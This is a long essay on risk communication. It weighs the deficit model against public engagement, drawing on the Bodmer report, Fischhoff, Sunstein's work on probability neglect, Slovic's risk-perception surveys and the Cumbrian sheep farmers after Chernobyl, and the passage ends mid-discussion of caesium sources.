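# Public fear and anger about risk: correcting them with information or engaging with them

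## The deficit model and the dispute over public fear

Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinion about dangers between the people who assess or create them and the people who live with them. Examples include vaccine leaflets, public meetings about a waste dump, and a minister's statement about beef safety. Researchers and officials have argued for decades about what to do when people are more afraid of a technology, or angrier about it, than the estimated danger seems to explain.

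In 1985, a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *The Public Understanding of Science*. The group, led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer, remarked that a whooping cough vaccine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing deformity aroused considerable concern, yet parents who knew they carried a genetic risk would often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having a child with an abnormality. It gave this contrast as a reason to teach people about risk and statistics.

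The parents had a possible answer. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, the American psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) pointed out that people never decide about a risk in isolation. They may sensibly take a large risk that brings a large benefit and refuse a small one that brings none. A couple with a genetic disorder in the family must accept the 1 in 10 chance to have a child at all, whereas an injection puts a healthy baby at risk on somebody else's advice. But the injection also protects the baby from a dangerous disease, and a parent who has never seen whooping cough may give that little weight. In that case the parent does lack a fact, so it is unclear whether the doctor should correct the fear or hear it out.

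People who want to correct public fear with information are often accused of holding the deficit model, the assumption that people fear or oppose a technology because they lack knowledge, so supplying the facts will persuade them. Their opponents favour public engagement, a two-way exchange in which what the public says can change how experts define and study a risk or how governments control it. Other practitioners work on the emotion itself, including the American consultant Peter Sandman, whose formula for risk adds "outrage" to hazard.

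### What the public is supposed to lack

Institutions facing a hostile public have blamed a lack of knowledge, calm and trust, roughly in that order. If the problem is a lack of knowledge, the remedy is to teach people, but if it is a lack of calm, someone has to soothe them before they will take in the facts. Fischhoff described the result as an exchange of insults in which experts call the public hysterical and the public calls the experts evil. The charge of hysteria often comes with the claim that people want zero risk. Fischhoff judged the evidence for that claim thin and noted that it is convenient for anyone whose plans have met opposition.

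Attributing public fear to a lack of trust still places the fault in the audience. It sounds more respectful than attributing the fear to a lack of knowledge, because it concedes that the institution has a reputation to repair. But if a community distrusts a company because the company hid data from it, that distrust is reasonable, and a campaign to rebuild trust would aim to make the community less well informed.

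### From reactor disputes to the Bodmer report

Disputes over nuclear power and chemicals in the 1960s and 1970s led researchers to ask why experts and the public ranked risks so differently. Ignorance of the death toll explained only part of the difference. According to Fischhoff, one of the field's earliest results was that laypeople could agree with experts about how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. One possible reason is that laypeople give more weight to the potential for catastrophe, a pattern that the psychologist Paul Slovic later mapped in surveys. Scientists can try to estimate how large a catastrophe might be, but in Fischhoff's view, how much that possibility should count is a matter of public policy.

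*Beyond Numbers*, a chapter on risk perception, opens with a 1983 speech in which William Ruckelshaus, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, called for a government-wide process for managing risks that involved the public. He quoted Thomas Jefferson's view that if the people seem too unenlightened to exercise control, the remedy is to leave control with them and "to inform their discretion". Both sides of the later dispute could have cited Jefferson, who assumed that the public might need instruction but did not make their power depend on it.

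Bodmer's group, whose members included the broadcaster David Attenborough and the physicist John Ziman, reported two years later. Critics often cite their report as the founding statement of the deficit model. The group expected better public understanding of science to make the country richer, improve public and private decisions and enrich individual lives. They thought hostility or indifference to science weakened British industry. They were more careful about public controversies. They wrote that decisions would improve because people who understand an issue are likely to decide better than people who do not, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". They did not expect this understanding to produce automatic consensus on nuclear power or acid rain. Where people wanted new drugs but opposed animal experiments, they left it to society to judge whether the end justified the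 means.

None of that fits the deficit model well, but the group's treatment of safety fits it better. They observed that some people seemed to demand absolute safety from nuclear power stations and medicines while accepting much lower standards in private transport. They mentioned that beliefs about the power of large organizations and the freedom of the individual might play a part, but did not discuss either further. Instead, they turned to the mistaken impression that science can deliver absolute safety, and to people's ignorance of comparative risks.

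The evidence behind the diagnosis was weak, as the group partly admitted. Nearly all of those who submitted evidence worked professionally with science, and they all agreed that the public understood too little of it. Most surveys of adults had measured attitudes rather than understanding. In one American survey in the report that linked the two, 90% of the people most interested in science and most knowledgeable about it thought that its benefits had outweighed its harms, compared with 66% of the least attentive. This correlation may arise because people who already like science are more likely to learn about it. The group asked for research on whether greater understanding has the effects its promoters intend.

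### How the deficit model got its name

Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded eleven projects of this kind between 1987 and 1990, and the criticism came out of that programme. In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, Nerlich (2017) traced the term "deficit model" to Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, who coined it in a draft paper of May 1988 to attack the idea it described. Wynne's study of Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident later became one of the critics' best-known cases. Ziman, who had sat on Bodmer's group, wrote in 1991 that "a simple deficit model" could not account for many of the programme's results.

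Nerlich had trouble finding people who had actually held the deficit model. One who did was J. H. Fremlin, whose book on power production Wynne and Robin Millar used as their illustration in 1988. Fremlin was baffled that people worried more about their energy supply than about the far greater hazards in what they eat, drink and breathe, and he blamed "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation" from the media. Nerlich looked quickly through the Bodmer report and found no endorsement of the model, but the policy scholar Roger Pielke sent her a passage that comes close. In it the group noted that people who knew more about science gave more support to basic research, and concluded that scientists should explain basic research better. Bodmer's colleagues seem to have held a mild version of the model, in which knowledge would improve people's judgement and cure some unreasonable demands but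 not guarantee agreement.

The critics' case also had gaps. Nerlich quotes Martin Bauer, a researcher on public attitudes to science, recalling that some members of the programme were hardly on speaking terms and that they split over whether to use quantitative or qualitative methods. The programme's 1996 summary volume left out its three quantitative projects. Yet an overview of the survey research, published in *Nature* in 1989, had tentatively reported that better-informed people tended to have more positive attitudes to science. Readers who knew the programme only through that volume would have missed the findings most favourable to the deficit model.

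"Deficit model" is still mostly a critics' label. In Physics Today's *Exploring the challenges of science communication*, for instance, a commentator accused the US National Academies of following the model because they had recommended repeating a message of scientific consensus through many channels. Few people defend the model by name, though many more practise it. The science journalist David Dickson defended it, arguing that communicators in a controversy must make sure that public positions rest on current knowledge. *Why does the idea of the public deficit always return* also defends it, as necessary to science communication though not sufficient. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) treated the model's persistence after years of contrary research as a puzzle.

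### From numbers to partners

Fischhoff had offered one explanation in 1995, that each new industry with a risk problem starts from the beginning and repeats its predecessors' mistakes. He had made some of those mistakes himself, and he called his history speculative because nobody had documented the subject systematically. In his account, communicators pass through seven strategies, each beginning with the words "All we have to do is".

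Experts start by getting the numbers right and telling the public nothing. Often that is enough, because many risks attract no attention. If one does, the earlier silence looks suspicious. The experts then tell people the numbers, and find that the numbers need explaining. The choice of what to count also involves a value judgment. An analyst who counts premature deaths will rank hazards differently from one who counts lost years of life, because the second measure gives more weight to the deaths of the young.

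The experts next try to explain what the numbers mean. Fischhoff took this stage seriously, and his own research belonged to it. His "mental models" method begins with a diagram of the factors scientists believe create and control a hazard. Researchers then interview people about how they think the hazard works, compare their beliefs with the diagram, and write messages that fill the gaps and correct the errors. A colleague, Jon Merz, modelled patients' decisions about carotid artery surgery and found that only a few of the many possible side effects made a practical difference to the choice. Communicators at this stage still supply missing facts, but they have to find out which facts are missing and whether they matter.

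If explanation fails, a communicator may point out that people already accept similar risks, as in the whooping-cough comparison. Fischhoff wrote that such comparisons are usually unpopular and often disingenuous. Sandman, Slovic and another risk researcher, Vincent Covello, had printed tables of them in a manual for chemical plant managers, with repeated warnings in capital letters that using the data could severely damage the user's credibility. Showing people that the technology is a good deal for them is better, because it takes benefits into account and acknowledges a right to compensation. But people may be suspicious of the communicator's wording, since "twice the risk" and "one more chance in a million" can describe the same change and may lead people to demand quite different compensation.

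The last two strategies, treating people nicely and making them partners, concern the relationship with the public. People want to be treated nicely because they fear that those who show them no respect also mean to deprive them of a say. But politeness that leads to nothing looks like an attempt to placate them. Making people partners means asking them early enough for their answers to affect the analysis. Residents may know things that the analysts do not about their own exposure, or about whether an evacuation plan would work. Fischhoff also observed that people who feel an authority has treated them shabbily discover that being disgruntled gives them no legal standing, while complaining about a risk does. Some of what officials hear as fear of a chemical may therefore be anger about a procedure, which information about the chemical will not resolve.

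Fischhoff's list has an eighth entry after the seven strategies, "All of the above". Each stage builds on the ones before it, so a partnership still needs sound numbers and clear explanations. Later writers often described one model as replacing another, which omitted this point.

### Dialogue becomes official

The account that replaced the deficit model owes much to *Science and Society*, which a House of Lords committee published in 2000, after British quarrels over genetically modified food and BSE, or "mad cow disease". The committee heard from both camps, since its two specialist advisers were Wynne and John Durant, who had worked on the survey research of the 1980s. Lord Jenkin, who led the inquiry, summarised the report in a debate in the House (Hansard, 2001). The committee had found "a crisis of trust" alongside great public interest in popular science. It warned that people who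 reject an expert's statement may be objecting that the expert has reduced the whole matter to a scientific question and shut out their other concerns, rather than rejecting science itself. The committee wanted a presumption of openness among regulators, and "a new mood of dialogue" in place of one-way instruction.

Officials quickly adopted the new language. In the preface to *Science and the Public* (2000), by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust, the science minister and the Trust's director called the deficit model "less relevant today" and announced an engagement model. *Deficits and dialogues* (2011), a chapter on this history, describes the change as happening "almost overnight".

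Ways of thinking changed more slowly. In the same debate in which Jenkin declared the old approach finished, according to Hansard, Lord Winston, who chaired the parent committee, said that people's objections to science are often greater before the issues have been clearly explained than after. He cited the protests over stem-cell research, saying that nobody wrote to complain once Parliament had voted. But people also stop writing when they have lost. Dialogue can rest on the older assumption too. If its purpose is to win back trust, officials may judge it by whether people come to agree with them, as they would have judged a leaflet.

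Forty years after the Bodmer report, the Royal Society returned to the subject in *Science for society* (2026). The report describes a dramatic shift towards two-way engagement and calls the Lords report pivotal, but finds many of the problems of 1985 still relevant. It draws on a 2025 survey of British attitudes in which 87% of people trusted scientists who work for universities, while fewer trusted those in industry and government. This is hard to reconcile with a general crisis of trust, and suggests that people's trust depends on whom the scientist works for. Three-fifths of respondents felt that they heard too little about science, and respondents also wanted more dialogue, so the public does not seem to share the experts' sense that one must choose between information and dialogue. The survey also found that opinion on artificial intelligence was very polarised.

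The Royal Society also reports that researchers' employers often do not treat engagement as a core part of the job, and that financial pressure has eliminated many of the posts that supported it. One of its recommendations is to gather better evidence on informal engagement, such as science festivals and discovery centres. Bodmer's group had recommended much the same for public understanding.

### Where the sides part

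Evidence can settle much of the disagreement, at least in part. The deficit model predicts that people who receive accurate information will change their attitudes. If they learn the facts and stay afraid, the model is wrong, even where the experts are right about the hazard. The case for listening depends heavily on how often the public was right in past scares. Its judgement of danger deserves a hearing if people usually feared the right things. If they were usually wrong, their views on fairness or consent may still deserve a hearing, but basing safety policy on their fears would waste money and lives.

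Supporters of engagement also make a factual claim, that exchange with the public changes decisions, or at least makes them better or more legitimate. If it changes nothing, it is only the politeness that the communicators Fischhoff describes tried before partnership.

The effect of frightening messages matters most when experts want people to be more afraid. Fremlin and Bodmer's group faced a public more worried than they were. With advanced AI, some of the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the people building the technology. A warning may move people to act, leave them numb, or turn their anger on whoever gave it.

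## The case for correcting public fear with facts

The best argument for correcting public fear starts from the fact that a country has limited money and attention to spend on safety, and it doesn't assume that the public is stupid. Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor then at the University of Chicago, argue that fear draws both towards vivid hazards, and people die from duller ones that were neglected. On this view, officials who defer to a mistaken fear allow deaths they could have prevented.

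### Lives bought at different prices

Breyer (1993), in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, found three faults in the way American agencies regulated health risks. They spent enormous sums trying to remove the last traces of a hazard, which he called tunnel vision. They picked their targets more or less at random. Their programmes were also inconsistent, because agencies put very different values on a life and often ignored the dangers that their own rules created. A law-journal review with the same title as the book retells his example of the rules on sewage disposal. The rules were meant to save one life every five years, but they also gave operators a reason to burn the waste, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year, or ten over the same five years.

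Another review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle* cites some workplace rules on benzene that cost about $180 million per "statistical life", which means one fewer death, on average, among the people a rule protects. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) put the cost of rules on steering columns and space heaters at only $100,000 per life, against well over $10 million for rules on certain carcinogens. They also cited an estimate that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same amount differently.

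The last figure is open to some doubt because it comes from an unpublished 1994 doctoral dissertation, and Kuran and Sunstein themselves refer readers to a sceptical article on such data by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. In *Regulating Risks* (1995), a review of Breyer's book, the economist Robert Pollak had doubts about the quantitative risk assessment behind all these tables, though his review is otherwise a useful short account of the argument. Also, no law directs the money saved on benzene to steering columns. But the gap between the cheap rules and the expensive ones is at least a hundredfold, so it would still be large if the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

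The expected number of deaths from a hazard is the chance that one exposed person dies, multiplied by the number of people exposed. Suppose that an abandoned chemical dump gives each of its 5,000 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from a gruesome cancer, and that a contaminant with no taste or smell gives each of 200 million water drinkers a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of dying from something unremarkable. The dump would cause half a death a year and the contaminant 400. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, accepts that one person can sensibly ignore odds like those of the water drinkers. A government can't, because of the number of deaths. Television crews will cover the dump, but if $10 million a year would remove either hazard, each life saved would cost $20 million at the dump and $25,000 in the water supply.

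The sum in this example leaves out who bears the risk and why. Each neighbour of the dump bears fifty times the risk of a water drinker, perhaps so that a company could save money on disposal. Someone could accept every number in the previous paragraph and still object to that.

### How alarm becomes evidence

The availability heuristic partly explains why attention would go to the dump. People judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This usually works, since common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it goes wrong when an event is memorable for some other reason. More people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and the proportion then falls steadily as the memory fades. Sunstein counted 940 references to shark attacks in American newspapers and magazines in a single month in the summer of 2001, though he could find no reliable evidence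 that attacks had increased.

Individual errors of this kind would partly cancel out if people made them independently. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein wanted to explain why millions of people make the same error together. They called the process an availability cascade and illustrated it with four imaginary residents near a suspected dump. If A, B and C become convinced that the dump is spreading cancer, D may believe it too, because she reasonably assumes that her friends cannot all be wrong. Anyone who then talks to D hears the same worry from a fourth person.

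In a second version, C is not convinced but says he is, because he does not want to look stupid or callous. D hears three neighbours who sound alarmed, does not know that one of them is pretending, and becomes sincerely frightened. Kuran and Sunstein insist that nobody in the story has to be irrational. D cannot test the soil herself, and it makes sense to rely on people who may know more. But the four people may be passing round one piece of evidence and counting it four times. Activists, companies and politicians who understand this can set off a cascade on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability entrepreneurs".

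Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company had put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an old canal, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. Houses and a school followed. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed, and two years later a resident, Lois Gibbs, began taking a petition door to door. The state health commissioner declared an emergency. A study that found chromosome damage in eleven of thirty-six residents leaked before anyone had reviewed it and made the front page of the *New York Times*. A panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings had little effect. In May 1980 residents held two officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 families,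 on top of the 239 the state had already agreed to move. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion to the cleanup.

Kuran and Sunstein report that later studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among the residents. Their source is not neutral. It is a publication of the American Council on Science and Health whose subtitle refers to the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Their conclusion is also narrower than their tone suggests. They say it remains unproven that the contamination was ever a significant risk to anyone, which does not prove that it wasn't. The residents also had more than gossip to go on. There were chemicals in the ground, and tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements. The health commissioner had called the place a "great and imminent peril", so if this was a cascade,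 officials helped to start it.

Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, is a clearer example because the competing estimates can be compared directly. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, calculated that it would give cancer to about one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran the story in front of an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. One worried caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA's figure was one in 111,000, but by the time it appeared, shops and schools had already got rid of their apples. The agency later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel thought even that was too high. Kuran and Sunstein mention in a footnote that two scientists still maintained in 1998 that the scare had rested on solid science.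 The council's figures also imply that at least 20 million children were exposed, so even the EPA's final estimate would mean about 80 cancers.

A true belief can spread in the same way as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades, and say that such campaigns often do good by shaking people out of their apathy. So calling an alarm a cascade does not refute it, and someone still has to measure the hazard to find out whether the alarm is justified.

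### When the odds drop out

Vivid memories make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Sunstein distinguished this from what he called probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. He admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell which of the two is happening.

His clearest evidence came from two psychologists, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to stay out of it. For some the bad outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The chance of it also varied from person to person. These were the median answers:

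| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99% chance of losing $20 costs $19.80 on average, and a 1% chance costs 20 cents. People facing the cash penalty therefore offered about the right amount to avoid the 99% chance and a little too much to avoid the 1% chance. A shock has no market price, but if avoiding a 99% chance of one is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, yet people offered $7. Rottenstreich and Hsee explained this by suggesting that some outcomes are "affect-rich", meaning that the thought of them arouses strong feeling, and that people give even a small chance of these outcomes a lot of weight.

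Nobody in this study paid anything or received a shock, so the answers are people's guesses about what they would do. In other experiments that Sunstein describes, people waited through a countdown for a possible shock, and their physical reactions depended on the shock's strength but not its probability. A person who expects to be just as tense at 1% as at 99% has a reason to pay to avoid the wait, so some of that $7 may be a fair price for avoiding the worry.

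Sunstein used a problem closer to the ones regulators face, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and half the students read that the cancer was gruesome and "eats away at the internal organs". With the plain description, the tenfold higher risk raised the average payment by 173%, from $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, it raised the payment by 81%, from $133 to $241. Sunstein had predicted a smaller percentage increase for the gruesome description, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in dollars the two increases were nearly the same ($123 and $108). The study gives only weak support to the idea that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability.

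A tenfold difference in risk only about doubled what the students would pay, which does show that people are generally bad at small probabilities. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found a starker result in a study of insurance, where average willingness to pay was the same for a 1 in 100,000 risk as for a 1 in 10 million risk. People can make this mistake without being afraid, so an official who calmed everybody down would still have an audience that could not tell those two risks apart.

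Sunstein used these results against scholars who say that the public has a "rival rationality", a different and perhaps richer way of weighing risks than the experts have. He agreed that ordinary people care about things that death tolls don't measure, such as pain and unfairness. But paying almost as much to avoid a 1% chance as a 99% chance looks like a mistake rather than a value, and he thought such mistakes explained much of the disagreement between experts and the public. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that he had overlooked how far disputes about risk are disputes between cultural outlooks.

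### What the fear itself does

Fear can also do harm directly, through what people do to escape it. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of terrorism spread quickly, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. A White House commission took 45 days to propose new security measures, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law. The estimated cost was $400 million a year to taxpayers and more than $6 billion to society as a whole. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures may also have caused deaths. By making flying slower and more expensive, they gave some travellers a reason to drive, which is far more dangerous.

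The same thing can happen without new rules if people are too frightened to fly. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, list driving instead of flying among the harms of overreaction. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size is less certain because it depends on how many people actually drive instead. When Sunstein imagines the weeks after a suspicious crash, frightened passengers take the train or stay at home, and neither is especially dangerous.

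The measurable harm from the Alar scare was financial. Apple growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that children's health also suffered, because children eat fewer apples when apples are more expensive, but they give no figures. They also include parents' lost sleep among the harms. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein treats fear as a harm in itself that also leads to other harms.

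Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What* that there is usually no safe option, because precautions create hazards of their own. For example, strict limits on genetically modified crops might prevent some ecological harm, but they might also keep out crops that are better for health or for the land. The rule "better safe than sorry" gives no way to choose between these risks. When it seems to, he argues, that is often because one danger comes to mind more easily than the other.

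### Putting distance between the alarm and the decision

If all this is right, telling people the facts will not be enough, because elected politicians have to respond to the alarm while it lasts. Breyer wanted a new independent agency with the prestige and authority to set priorities across many kinds of risk. Kuran and Sunstein proposed several smaller changes, including expert peer review, a stronger role for cost-benefit analysis and a government website where anyone could look up the size of a risk. They also wanted officials to consider anonymous polls, since people who privately doubt an alarm may not say so publicly. More cautiously, they defended laws that let food producers sue over statements the speaker knew to be false, but admitted that the threat of a lawsuit might silence people who knew of a real danger.

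Sunstein (2001) put the case most bluntly in a draft of his essay *The Laws of Fear*, concluding that sensible law "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". He is more careful elsewhere. He and Kuran write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, bicycles need not come first. People who know the facts may still decide, on reflection, that some deaths matter more to them than others. A democratic government may act on that judgment, but it should not act on a factual mistake.

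It is difficult to decide whether a public demand is a considered value or a blunder, and the officials who decide will be the same ones the reform has just protected from the public. The reform also faces a practical obstacle. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a study of why politicians build erratic regulators, concludes that most proposals of this kind conflict with democratic responsiveness, the principle elected officials care about most when they design a programme. It identifies only one plausible way to make policy more coherent, which is to give the agencies more resources and so more control over the agenda.

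### Mistaken fears and removable fears

Everything above supports the claim that some public fears are mistaken, but Sunstein is surprisingly pessimistic about whether facts will remove them. At Love Canal the local health department handed out the results of controlled studies, which showed no sign of leukaemia. Gibbs recalled that the numbers "had no meaning" for the residents. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet, burst into tears and took it as the reason they were ill. In Fischhoff's terms, the department had reached the stage of telling people the numbers but had not yet tried explaining them, so the episode counts against bare figures more than against information in general.

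Sunstein had other reasons for doubt, though. He cited studies in which discussing a tiny risk made people more worried, even when they mostly heard reassurance from apparently trustworthy sources. When the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting industry and government estimates of a danger, they put more weight on the higher one, whichever source it came from. A leaflet that fairly sets out both sides might therefore frighten its readers. Sunstein knew of no strategy that reliably calms people about an unlikely hazard. His best suggestion was to change the subject and let time pass. He noted that President Bush, wanting Americans to fly again after 11 September 2001, called flying patriotic and did not mention the odds.

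Sunstein is less pessimistic about raising people's concern than about reducing it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he points out that people protect themselves better when reminded of cases that went wrong, so the mechanism that makes them exaggerate small dangers can also make them take large ones seriously. He thinks an accountable government may use frightening images to discourage smoking or reckless driving, where the danger is real, and he expects these to work better than statistics.

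He limits his argument to cases where somebody knows the odds, at least roughly. Where nobody can assign a probability, and so there is none to neglect, he accepts that it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He was unsure whether the anthrax letters of October 2001 were such a case. He thought the public's fear was out of proportion, but also that extensive precautions may have been justified, because no one knew how likely a major outbreak was.

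That leaves mistaken fear that can be measured and that persists despite information. Sunstein argues that the government should educate people if it can. If it can't, it may reasonably pay to reduce the risk, provided that this is cheap enough and the relief is worth the money. He thinks officials should cut a tiny risk to zero if they can do so at little cost and the public can see the result. He adds that this can backfire, since a compulsory label on genetically modified food, for instance, may persuade shoppers that there was something to fear.

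## The case that fear and anger carry information

Sunstein treats fear that persists after people have the facts as a harm that a government may sometimes have to spend money to relieve. His opponents think he is ignoring evidence, because a frightened or angry person may have noticed something that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as who chose the risk, who profits from it, or whether the people in charge have lied before. The evidence for this view comes from surveys of how people rate hazards, interviews with sheep farmers after the Chernobyl accident, and research on the content of fear and anger.

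### What people rate when they rate a risk

In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, working in Oregon, gave people a list of thirty activities and technologies and asked them to consider the risk of dying from each. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice the risk. They were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business and community club, and 15 professional risk assessors. Slovic printed the rankings in *Perception of risk* (1987), his summary of the research for the journal *Science*. These are five of the thirty items, with 1 as the riskiest:

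| Item | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each item killed in a year, but the laypeople's did not. League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, yet estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. They ranked it first partly because they expected its death toll to multiply far more in a disastrous year than that of any other item. But most of the thirty items carried little risk of disaster, so disaster could not explain the rest of the ratings.

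The researchers therefore asked about other qualities of each risk. Participants rated it on nine seven-point scales, including whether people take it on voluntarily, whether it kills immediately or later, how well science understands it, how much control an exposed person has over it, and whether it kills people singly or in large numbers. All four groups gave similar ratings, and nuclear power came at or near the bad end of every scale. The experts largely agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, but still ranked it twentieth for risk. They seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths, while the laypeople took it to mean something wider.

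In a larger survey, people rated 81 hazards on eighteen qualities. Many of the qualities went together, so hazards rated as involuntary also tended to be rated as uncontrollable and catastrophic. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces each group of related ratings with a single composite score, showed that two composites accounted for most of the variation. Slovic called one "dread", and it combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and a feeling of dread. The other, "unknown", combined being new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show harm. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread, and chemical technologies scored high on unknown.

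The dread score predicted laypeople's judgements best. The higher a hazard's score, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The score did not predict the experts' judgements in this way. A 1987 repeat of the survey gave similar results.

Slovic also argued that people react to an accident partly as a signal of what may follow. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. Nobody died, and experts expected few if any later cancers. Judged by deaths, the response was far out of proportion, since the accident brought tighter rules, public opposition and enormous costs to the whole industry.

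An accident can be strong evidence that experts have underestimated a risk, even if it kills few people. Suppose experts say that a serious accident will happen once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. A member of the public thinks there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the technology and that the true rate is once in 100 years. Then an accident happens within the first 100 years of operation. The chance of this was about 1% if the experts were right and 63% if they were wrong, so her confidence that they were wrong should rise from 10% to about 88%. The number of deaths does not affect this calculation. A train crash would change her mind much less, because long records have already established how often trains crash.

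### What the surveys leave open

Slovic's team averaged the ratings within each group before comparing hazards, which hid disagreements between individuals. When later researchers, including the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, looked at individuals, the same qualities explained much less of why one person fears a technology more than another does. The original groups were also small, and fifteen experts are too few to support confident generalisations about experts.

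The correlations also do not establish causation. Someone who already thinks nuclear power is very dangerous may call it uncontrollable for that reason. The label "dread" is a little misleading, because most of the ratings that make up the dread score are judgements about the hazard, so a person can give a technology a high score without fearing it.

A more awkward problem is that the early surveys asked about the risk of dying. If people gave a risk a higher score because it seemed unfair, they may have been answering a better question than the one asked, as Slovic supposed, or they may have let dislike distort a factual estimate, as Sunstein worries. The ratings are compatible with both explanations.

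Even if these qualities do shape people's judgements, a survey can't show that they should. Sunstein argued in 1997, for example, that when people call a risk voluntary, they often mean only that it would have been easy to avoid. If so, officials should consider how hard the risk is to avoid, not whether people call it voluntary. Slovic himself claimed only that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions", without offering a way to tell them apart, and that experts and the public each had something to learn from the other.

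### Three weeks that became twenty-six years

Most of Slovic's participants knew nuclear power only from the news, but the hill farmers in Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) had to live with its consequences. Wynne and his colleagues held long interviews with them in Cumbria, north-west England, where their sheep had eaten grass contaminated by fallout from Chernobyl.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and thunderstorms in early May washed radioactive caesium out of the clouds over upland Britain. The government told people there was no risk to health. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that on 13 May the agriculture ministry found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) More than five weeks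 later, on 20 June, the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

The ban was initially set at three weeks because lambs excrete about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall below the limit in a week and reach about 450 after three, provided that it ate no more caesium. The scientists thought it wouldn't, because their studies were of lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so tightly that plants can't take it up. But upland soil is acid and peaty, so caesium stays mobile in it and passes through the roots into the grass that the sheep eat. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists still expected levels to drop soon, and their mistake became clear only over the next two years.

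Hill farmers sell their lambs from late summer, so a ban that ended in July would have cost them little. An indefinite ban left them with more animals than their grass could feed. From August they could sell contaminated lambs if inspectors marked them with paint, but the marking made the price collapse. Lowland farmers bought the marked sheep cheaply, waited for the caesium to clear, and made a large profit. The scientists advised the hill farmers to wait. Some who waited also lost their compensation, because they had not sold within the set period.

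The farmers could have explained why they couldn't hold on to their lambs. Officials suggested keeping the lambs on the cleaner valley grass, which one farmer said would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another official mentioned straw as feed, which amazed farmers who had never known sheep to eat it. Scientists also tested bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, by spreading it on fenced plots and grazing sheep there. The farmers warned that sheep used to the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this, and later quietly abandoned the trial because of the problem the farmers had predicted.

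By then many farmers also questioned where the caesium had come from. The 150 Cumbrian farms that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant, once called Windscale, on the coast below these hills. In 1957 a reactor there had burned for days and spread caesium and iodine over much of the same area, and the authorities had kept the details secret for decades. The ministry's scientists replied that they could tell the two sources apart because caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 is about ten to one in old material from Sellafield, and it was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl.

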